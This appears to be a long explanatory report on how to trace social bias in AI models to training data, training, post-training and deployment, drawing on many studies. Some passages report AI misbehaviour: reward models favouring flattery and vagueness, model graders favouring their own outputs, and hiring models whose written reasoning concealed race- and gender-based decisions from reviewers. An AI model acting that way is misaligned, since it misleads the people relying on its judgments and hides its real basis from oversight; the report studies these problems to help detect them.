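PMI = log₂ (times the words appear together / times expected by chance)

A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles that frequency. Suppose "nurse" appears near "she" 150 times and near "he" 30 times, and chance predicts 50 of each. The PMI is log₂ (150/50), or about 1.6, for "she" and log₂ (30/50), or about −0.7, for "he". The difference is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, so relative to chance, "nurse" appears near "she" five times as often as near "he".

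The correction matters when one pronoun is more common than the other. If "he" is twice as common as "she", chance might produce 80 appearances of "nurse" near "he" and 40 near "she". If "nurse" actually appears 60 times near each, the text links it to "she" twice as strongly as to "he", even though the counts are equal, and the difference in PMI is 1.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on images. It used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned images. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict. The paper then took about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and calculated the share of women in the images captioned with each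 word, leaving out images that showed both men and women.

They compared these shares with results from two kinds of model. CLIP matches images with text, so they measured whether it linked each word more closely to pictures of women or of men. Stable Diffusion generates images, so they had it make 100 pictures for each word and counted the women. The correlation with the shares in the data was 0.75 to 0.84 for CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and about 0.80 for Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

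Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the data can predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure is roughly the square of the correlation, so it measures how much of the variation between words a straight line can account for, not how much of the bias came from the data. If the share of women in a generator's images were 20 percentage points lower than in the training images for every word, the correlation would be perfect, but the training images would not account for that gap. To detect amplification like this, the investigator has to compare the share of women in the generated images with the share in the training images.

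A model can also inherit a general tendency without copying the pattern for each word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) counted how often each term was masculine or feminine in the training data of speech translation models. Masculine forms were more common overall, but none of the models closely followed the pattern for individual terms. The models may have learned to use the masculine by default, which a term-by-term correlation would miss.

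A cruder approach is to count how often a text mentions each group. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the training texts it examines mention men more than women, and that models trained on them also lean male. With so few texts to compare, this match is only weak evidence that the texts caused the models' lean.

### When language models learn stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues ran the correlation test on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved during training. The checkpoints included models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, and ten versions of one model trained with different random seeds. A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

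Their matched sentences came from two collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% is meant to show no preference. After its early rise, the CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B changed little:

| Stage of OLMo 2 1B's training | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|
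| Before training | 46.1% |
| After 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% |
| After 7% of pre-training | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 59.7% |

Scores for individual topics can be misleading. On the pairs about religion, the untrained model scored 20.7%, although it could not have known anything about religion. Something else about the sentences, perhaps the length of their words, must have skewed the score. By the end of pre-training, the score had risen to 43.2%. The model had moved more than 22 points towards stereotypes, even though a score of 43.2% on its own looks like a mild preference against them.

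For the correlation test, Yahia and colleagues sampled the training text and counted how often the relevant words appeared within 40 words of each other. They then calculated the difference in PMI between the stereotyped and the alternative wording, and compared it with the model's preference. They also adjusted for sentence length and for how common the words were, since a model may prefer common words for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

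The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but from step 2,000 onward the correlation was positive and consistently significant on both sets of sentences, in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. Step 2,000 is about 0.1% of the way through pre-training for OLMo and 1.4% for Pythia. The correlation held for most types of bias, so no single topic can explain it, and in OLMo it stayed fairly stable through the later stages of training.

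Bias also rose with language skill. Across 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. This is weaker evidence that the model learned both from the same word patterns, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. The PMI test avoids this problem by comparing different sentences at the same point in training.

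Post-training left most of the stereotypes in place. To see how the models produced them, Yahia and colleagues added noise to the model's representation of the word that identified a group, such as "Italy", which disrupted its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the model's original internal state at one point at a time to find which points brought the preference back. In three model families, the same points mattered before and after post-training. Internal states copied from the pre-trained model to the post-trained one, or the other way round, restored the preference about as well as the model's own states. Some preferences changed in strength, with stereotyping of professions rising by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and falling by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

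Yahia and colleagues present evidence that ordinary post-training did not remove these preferences from these models. They conclude that developers need to act during pre-training to reduce bias effectively, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they didn't test post-training designed to remove the preferences. Post-training can also add a bias, as it did with Qwen 2.5's preference for China.

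The models were also much smaller than the leading models of 2026. None had more than 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and those in the experiments on seeds and text mixtures had about 1 billion or fewer. Both sets of sentences are several years old, and they measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, not how it would make a decision such as whom to hire. The researchers also tried a newer type of test that asks multiple-choice questions, but the smaller models often favoured one answer letter whatever the question, which can make a biased model look neutral.

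### Changing the data and training again

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the data caused the bias. To test this, researchers can change one thing in the data, train the model again and compare the results. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) did this with posts by US Republicans and Democrats on Twitter (now X). Training a model from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned existing models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families.

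The researchers had each model complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify the results as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 1.86 times as high for "We are" as for "They are" before fine-tuning, and 4.61 times as high afterwards. Hostility to outsiders grew even more. The odds of a negative sentence were 1.83 times as high for "They are" as for "We are" before fine-tuning, and 6.5 times as high afterwards.

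This shows that the posts changed the models, but not which part of the posts was responsible. Hu and colleagues therefore used a sentiment tool to find positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on the full data and on six reduced versions, which left out half or all of the positive sentences, the negative sentences or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced both biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and almost eliminated the preference for "us".

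This is good evidence that GPT-2's additional bias came from those sentences. It would be stronger with a comparison model fine-tuned after removing the same number of sentences at random, to rule out an effect of having less data. The experiment also tested only fine-tuning on a small, old model, so it may not show what happens when developers remove similar text from the pre-training data of a large one.

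Comparing single training runs is risky, because the random seed also affects bias. Yahia and colleagues' ten versions of Pythia 410M learned from the same text, but their overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.94 points. On physical appearance, which has only 72 pairs, they differed by up to 19.44 points, or 14 pairs.

Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit, a large discussion site, but the seed results make the comparison hard to interpret. The overall CrowS-Pairs score was 56.2% with Reddit and 56.3% without it, and the StereoSet scores were 61.0% and 60.4%. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. Each text mixture had only one training run, so chance could account for many of these changes. Across all 25 mixtures, the physical appearance scores spanned 15.28 points, less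 than the spread from seeds alone in the smaller Pythia model.

Filtering the text produced one of the largest changes. When a mixture kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, which is more than the overall spread between seeds. The StereoSet score fell by only two points. The effect of a filter also depended on the collection being filtered. Keeping the top 10% of documents by another quality rating raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

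An investigator can calculate how many runs a comparison needs. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores of the ten seeds had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 1.21 points. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of runs for each version of the data is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1.21² / (change to detect)²

Detecting a two-point change takes about six runs of each version, and detecting a one-point change takes about 23. That many runs is affordable for a small screening model, but rarely for the pre-training of a large language model. Outside investigators often cannot see the training data of commercial models, so they may have to experiment on smaller open models, and the results may not apply to the commercial ones.

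### Repairing the data

The right repair depends on what is wrong with the data. If the system predicts the wrong thing, developers can choose a better target. When Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the healthcare algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients fell by 84%. In a separate comparison, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The number of conditions is still an imperfect target, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

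If the labels are faulty, developers can replace them and keep the rest of the data. Pierson and colleagues did this for knee x-rays in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients, and the standard severity grade that doctors assign from an x-ray accounted for only 9% of the difference. The researchers trained a model to predict patients' own pain reports from the x-rays. Its scores accounted for 43%, which suggests the x-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grade doesn't capture. An employer could also have managers regrade old applications with the names removed, though the new grades could still reflect prejudice about schools or hobbies.

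If the training data has too few examples of a group, developers can collect more or give the existing ones more weight. The improvements after *Gender Shades* suggest that companies can reduce such errors quickly, but the audits tested only finished products, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from better-balanced data. Rebalancing also doesn't correct biased decisions in the data. If Amazon's models learned from hiring decisions that disfavoured women, adding more women's résumés with the same low hiring rate would still have taught them that the word "women's" predicts rejection.

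Deleting the data that caused the bias is simpler, but the remaining data can still produce the same bias. Hu and colleagues had to remove all the positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" to undo the effect of the partisan posts. Amazon's changes covered only particular terms, so words such as "executed" could still have served as proxies for gender.

A repair for one group can also make the results worse for another. Suppose 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B take a blood test, and a simple model flags everyone above a single cut-off. The two groups have different healthy levels, so the best cut-off for one is not the best for the other. A model that minimises total errors will mostly suit group A. If developers give both groups equal weight, the cut-off moves towards the best value for group B:

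| | Group A error rate | Group B error rate | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 5% | 20% | 65 |
| Equal weight for both groups | 9% | 9% | 90 |

The gap disappears, but group A's error rate almost doubles and the model makes 25 more mistakes. Separate cut-offs, where the law allows them, could avoid much of the increase in errors.

In other cases, one group loses because places are limited. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those automatically put forward for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Of every 1,000 places, 288 would go to Black patients instead of White patients. The White patients who lost a place would be worse off, but this isn't a bias against them, because the places would go to sicker people.

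Changing a language model's training text can affect topics the developers didn't mean to change. When Yahia and colleagues left out FLAN, a collection of example tasks and answers, the overall CrowS-Pairs score fell by about a point, but the score for physical appearance rose. That rise may be due to chance, because they did only one run for each mixture and the topic has only 72 pairs. After any repair, developers should retest all the groups, not just the one they meant to help, and use several seeds if possible.

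## Looking for biases that arise in training and are not in the data

A finished model can have a bias that is absent from its training data or much milder there. Training can exaggerate a slight pattern, arrive by chance at one of several equally accurate models, or reward a preference that nobody intended. Shrinking a finished model can also harm some groups more than others. An investigator can test for each of these causes, but researchers still disagree about where several well-known biases come from.

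### Amplification

Suppose a program labels the cook in a photograph as a man or a woman, and 60% of the cooks in its training photographs are women. The program can identify the cook's gender in clear photographs, but in blurry ones it can only go by the 60/40 pattern. If it must give one answer and makes as few mistakes as possible, it will label the cook in every blurry photograph as a woman. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new photographs are blurry, and 60% of the cooks in both the clear and blurry ones are women. The program then labels 420 cooks in the clear photographs and all 300 in the blurry ones as women, or 72% in total. It mislabels 120 of the 400 men and none of the women.

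A program can become more biased than the data it was trained on, which researchers call amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a program that described what people were doing in photographs. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training images, but only 16% in the program's descriptions of new images. The imbalance grew for just under half of the activities. On average it grew by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities where one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples.

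The researchers then adjusted the program's answers together, aiming to keep each activity's share of men within five percentage points of the share in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, although men's share of the cooks rose only to 20%. Even a perfect adjustment would have left the answers as imbalanced as the training data.

Some amplification is unavoidable if a model is to be as accurate as possible, as Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) showed in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*. Suppose 75% of cases belong to class A and 25% to class B. Before any evidence about a case is considered, the odds favour A by 3 to 1, so the model should predict B only if the evidence favours B by more than 3 to 1. If the two classes overlap heavily, with averages only half a standard deviation apart, evidence that strong turns up in about 1%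 of cases. The most accurate model then predicts A 99% of the time, and correcting its predictions to reduce the amplification would add mistakes.

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of bias amplification that developers can remove without losing accuracy. It can occur even when both classes are the same size. Suppose each class has one strong clue, and hundreds of weak clues all point to class A. With few training examples, the usual training method gives each weak clue too much weight, and together these errors bias the model towards A. In simulations, this bias shrank as the number of training examples grew. In a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, removing overused clues eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions.

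*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) used an image task with artificial biases that the researchers controlled. Models amplified the biases mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the right answer. Hiring may well meet this condition, since it is much easier to read a name from a résumé than to predict future performance from it.

An investigator can measure amplification by subtracting the gap in the training labels from the gap in the model's outputs. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) does this for programs that grade the work of English learners. Suppose human graders passed 42% of English learners and 50% of other students, and a model trained on their grades passes 38% and 50%. The gap has grown from 8 percentage points to 12, so the amplification is 4 points.

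The investigator can then compare the model's probabilities with its decisions. If its average probability of a pass differs between the groups by 8 points, the model has learned the pattern accurately, and the extra 4 points come from converting probabilities into pass-or-fail decisions. If the probabilities already differ by 12 points, the extra 4 arose in training. In both cases, the model inherited 8 points of the gap from the graders, and the other 4 are emergent.

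### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

Several different models often fit the training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. Suppose that in an employer's records, good workers have both high test scores and unbroken careers. A model can predict performance equally well from either. The choice matters for applicants who took time off to raise children, but if the records contain few of them, the data does little to favor one predictor over the other, and the random seed may determine which one the model uses.

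Overall accuracy does not reveal the difference. Both of these models get 9,000 of 10,000 applicants right:

| | Errors among 9,000 applicants in group A | Errors among 1,000 applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 900 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 810 (9%) | 190 (19%) |

Developers can look for these biases by training the model several times on the same data with different random seeds. In the experiment by Yahia and colleagues, this produced large differences in bias scores. If the direction of the bias changes from seed to seed, the data did not determine that direction. If every version is biased in the same direction, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the training method. When the versions are equally accurate, developers can choose the fairest, but they should test it on new cases because it may have scored well by chance.

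*PowerBench* (2026) found a similar pattern across different companies' models. It measured, in eight languages, how often models refused requests that could shift power. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed between languages by at most 5 percentage points for any type of request. Individual models had much larger biases, but towards different languages, so these mostly cancelled out in the average. This is weaker evidence of underspecification than a comparison of seeds, because the models also differed in their data and post-training.

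### Compression

Developers often shrink a finished model to make it cheaper to run. They may delete weights that seem to matter little, store each weight less precisely, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one. These methods are designed to preserve performance on typical cases, so they can discard details that the model needs only for unusual ones. Those unusual cases often involve people from groups that are rare in the data.

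Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for both 9,500 patients from a common group and 500 from a rare one. After compression, the error rate is 5.2% for the common group and 15% for the rare group. A developer might accept the result because the overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.7%, even though the rare group's error rate has tripled.

An investigator can run the full-size model and the smaller version on the same cases and count, for each group, how many answers changed from right to wrong. Auditors should test the exact version that an employer or hospital uses, because an audit of the full-size model could miss a bias that appears only in the smaller one.

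### Preferences from post-training

Developers who use human feedback usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, including any that it scores highly by mistake.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models valued length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery more than people did, and traced this to biases in the models' training data. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model's ratings wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraphs.

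Human ratings have biases of their own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research finding that raters tend to favour answers to which a pre-trained model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would pass this preference on to the chatbot.

Reinforcement learning can also exaggerate a preference that the reward model has learned correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to a standard part of the method, which rewards the chatbot for high scores but penalises it for moving far from its starting version. For two possible answers, A and B, the best result under this rule is:

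new odds of A = starting odds of A × (odds that people prefer A)^(1/β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 1, it ends up giving answer A 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives answer A 98% of the time. Even with β = 1, a chatbot that started out giving answer A 80% of the time would end up giving it 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. They propose a different penalty that makes the chatbot match the preferences in the reward model.

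Post-training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning could leave answers either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Post-training can also reduce bias. When Hu and colleagues tested 77 language models, nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group over outsiders, but only some of the post-trained ones did. Kondapally and colleagues reduced dialect bias by training models to give the same trait scores to both dialect versions of a tweet.

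To find out whether post-training caused a bias, an investigator can run the same test on the model before and after each stage. If the bias appears during reinforcement learning, the investigator can then have the reward model score pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, and ask people to judge the same pairs. If people prefer the answers that the reward model scores higher, the bias probably came from the human ratings. If people have no preference but the reward model consistently scores one kind of answer higher, the fault may lie in how developers selected the ratings or trained the reward model.

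### Models that prefer text written by models

Some biases have proved harder to trace. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between products, scientific papers and films based on short descriptions. For each of 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, the models compared a description written by a person with one written by a language model, in both orders. The researchers also asked 13 research assistants to make the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

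| How often each chose the item described by a model | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, described by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, described by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, described by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, described by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, described by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, described by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for model-written descriptions as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the human preference, since those descriptions might be better. On this measure, the bias is large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. Only six human assistants judged each type of item, so the comparison depends heavily on a few people. The film result is also harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, and the two versions may have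 covered different parts of the plot.

The order of the descriptions also strongly affected the models' choices. A model that always picks the first description will choose the model-written one exactly half the time, regardless of the text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data and found that removing choices decided by order changed one model's result by as much as 42 percentage points. He also tested whether models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. For products, they chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest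 in the question, but his figures come from the original researchers' public data.

None of this shows where the shared preference comes from. Models could have inherited it from training data, because the web now contains much model-written text and developers often fine-tune on model-written answers. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human writing may contain signs of a marginalised identity, which would make the preference partly a familiar social bias. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, agree that researchers still need to separate the possible causes.

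Models may also favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes how Wataoka and colleagues found such a preference. It also reports that, as one model went through post-training, its own writing became more predictable but its preference for predictable writing barely changed. This suggests that the preference mostly forms before post-training. A more decisive test would be to train a model only on text from before chatbots existed. If it still preferred chatbots' writing, the cause could not be chatbot text in its training data.

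### Models that grade their own work

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked which was better. The model being tested had written one summary in each pair, and a person or another model had written the other. All three models tended to favour their own. If two models judge the same pairs, each containing one summary by each model, and both favour their own in most of them, their choices must differ on some pairs, so quality alone cannot explain both preferences.

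The researchers suspected that the models preferred their own work because they recognised it. When asked directly, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90% in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and this trend also held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

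But recognition may not be the cause. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Fine-tuning could have strengthened both recognition and preference by making a model rely more on the text and less on the order. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary. On one collection of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summaries now labelled as their own, but on the other the labels made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence for a causal link preliminary.

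Later studies that Żatuchin reviews point to a smaller and less consistent effect. One found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Another tested 20 models on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answers. On tasks with checkable answers, strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right.

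### Models that copy choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models pick up preferences that people do not have. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would make these choices, so the choices don't show a preference for Tenits itself.

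The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the sure payment more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. When the sure payment was worth only half as much as the lottery, they took it less often, but the currency people had chosen still made a difference. In a separate experiment, the models copied people's reported attitudes to losses about as strongly from a group of 43 people as from one of 10,583.

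The currencies are invented, so the models can't have learned to prefer Tenits from their training data. The bias came from the prompt, although the models could still have learned the general habit of following people's choices. The prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", which invites the reader to look for a preference. People might make the same inference, but there was no human group for comparison. To find out whether a screener is copying choices in this way, an auditor can remove any mention of earlier decisions from the prompt and see whether the bias disappears.

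### Hiring prompts that favoured Black and female candidates

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés with different names. Instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Adding such details raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. Every gap that appeared in realistic prompts favoured Black and female candidates, the opposite of what past discrimination would suggest.

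The researchers tested whether the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps by removing it, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking three leading models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group, so a human reviewer who read only the reasoning would not have found the bias.

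The direction of the gaps makes it unlikely that the models simply copied past hiring decisions. But their training text also contains diversity policies and arguments about discrimination, and developers may have used fine-tuning examples meant to prevent bias against these groups, so post-training could have overcorrected. Without access to the data and to earlier versions of the models, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

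Karvonen and Marks were nevertheless able to repair several open models. As a model reads a résumé, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for White and Black names in a separate set of examples, and used the difference to find a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. Then they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

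new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If White names average 5 along the race direction and Black names average 1, the repair sets the position to 3 for everyone and leaves other directions unchanged. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced a bias that appeared when the only clue to race was membership in a university's alumni group.

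The repair lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. To use it, an employer needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models do not usually provide. The repair shows that the decisions depended on these directions inside the model, but not how training created the bias.

### Whether models only mirror their data

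*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, July 2026) gives three replies to the common view that a biased model simply reflects its training data and that the remedy is cleaner data. Models exaggerate the biases in their data. They also develop new ones, such as a preference for model-written text and biases towards invented groups in a hiring game. Many biases have also grown from one generation of models to the next.

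The argument from amplification is the strongest because researchers have measured amplification where they could inspect the data. Cleaner data would still reduce much of it, since a model has less to exaggerate when the original pattern is weaker. But cleaner data would not reliably fix the bias that comes from weak clues, which can arise even when the classes are balanced.

The argument from new biases is weaker. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call the preference for model-written text "unlikely to be traceable to AI training data", but Laurito and colleagues did not search the models' training data and left open where the preference comes from. Growth in bias between generations doesn't show that training is the source either, because companies change the data as well as the training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also suggest that biased outputs flow back into the data for the next model,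 which would mean the growth comes at least partly from the data.

They also acknowledge that nearly all the research they cite comes from people without access to the training data. Someone who cannot search the data can't show that a pattern is absent from it and can report only that they have not found it. The same limit applies to the mirror view, whose supporters often have no access to the data either.

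Even access to the training data may not show where a bias came from. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examines a model trained on hospital notes that researchers can search. It compares differences between patient groups in the model's word predictions with those in the notes. In 21 of 32 significant results, the differences were in opposite directions. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave words for active choices, such as "declined", a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias came from the model, not its training data.

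The evidence does not support that conclusion. If the model and the notes were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 results would conflict by chance, and 21 or more would conflict about 5.5% of the time. The 32 results also overlap, which makes a lopsided count more likely. The audit searched only the hospital notes, but ClinicalBERT started from BERT, which Google had already trained on books and Wikipedia. The audit also sorted the notes by the race in each patient's record, whereas the model learned from the words in the text, which may not mention race.

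Open models offer a better test because outsiders can search all their training data, compare versions from each stage of training, and retrain them with a suspected pattern removed from the data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues recommend that companies give auditors the same kind of access to commercial models, including earlier versions and information about the sources of the data. The size of the data remains a problem. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that patterns in web-scale text are hard to detect and measure.

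### What to rule out before calling a bias unexplained

An investigator should work through the following possibilities, and record which ones they could not check:

- The gap may be due to chance, the order of the options, or the number of tests. Repeat the test on fresh cases, and reverse the order.
- The difference may be justified. Check whether the two versions differ in quality or content, and ask enough people to judge them without knowing the source.
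- Something in the prompt may cause the bias, such as an instruction, a company description or a report of earlier decisions. Remove one part at a time.
- The pattern may be in the pre-training text, the fine-tuning examples, the human ratings, or text that another model wrote. If nobody has searched one of these, write "not searched", not "absent".
- The model may have amplified a mild pattern. Compare the gap in the data with the gaps in the model's probabilities and final decisions.
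- The random seed may have decided the outcome. Train several versions if possible.
- Compression may have caused the errors. Test the full-size model on the same cases.
- Post-training may have added the preference. Test versions from before and after each stage, and test the reward model separately.
- The bias may have formed after release. Compare the system's current behaviour with a copy saved at launch.

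## Looking for biases that form while a system is in use

A system that remembers its decisions and their results can pass every test before release and still become biased later. In the experiment with invented currencies, the researchers wrote other people's choices into the prompt, but a hiring system with a memory builds up its own history as it works. That history can lead to biased decisions even if nothing in the training data favours any group.

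### A hiring game with invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills 40 jobs, one at a time. Each job has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and the player knows only which group each applicant belongs to. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

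The jobs fall into four types based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. No group is better suited to any type of job, but both people and models sorted the groups into different types.

The researchers measured this sorting with a stratification index. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a group's hires are spread over the job types. If p is the share of the group's hires in a given type:

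entropy = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the four job types

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the groups

A group spread evenly over the four job types has an entropy of 2 bits and scores 0, while a group confined to one type has an entropy of 0 and scores 2. If a group gets 8 jobs of one type and 2 of another, its entropy is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72, so it scores 2 − 0.72 = 1.28 bits.

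Fair random hiring also scores above zero, because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely spread evenly across the four types. A group that gets 4, 3, 2 and 1 jobs of the four types scores 0.15. Random hiring scored 0.25 on average over 40 rounds. Over 400 rounds it would score about 0.02, so an auditor needs to compare a system with random choice over the same number of decisions.

| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
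|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The human figure comes from 200 online participants, and each model played 30 games with each type of prompt. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which spread the groups slightly more evenly than random choice would. Models that did better on a standard test of stereotyped answers tended to do worse in this game. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the researchers have since tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models still sort more.

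The index doesn't measure how many jobs each group gets. Suppose the Tufa get 28 jobs, seven of each type, and every other group gets four, one of each type. The index is 0, although the Tufa got seven times as many jobs as any other group. An auditor should therefore calculate selection rates too.

### Why early luck lasts

The psychological explanation is older than the experiments on language models. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths showed that a decision-maker can form false stereotypes just by looking for good results and stopping once it finds them, even without prejudice, inattention or too little contact with a group.

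They simulated a player who repeatedly chooses someone from one of four groups to ask for help. The player starts with no information and updates its estimate for a group after each attempt:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The player's estimate for each of the four groups starts at 1/2. If the player tries the red group first and gets help, the estimate for that group rises to 2/3, and a second success raises it to 3/4, while the other three stay at 1/2. The player picks each group with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that the group is the best one, so the player now tends to return to the red group. Every group actually helps 90% of the time, so the red group usually helps again. The estimates for the other groups stay too low because only more contact could raise them.

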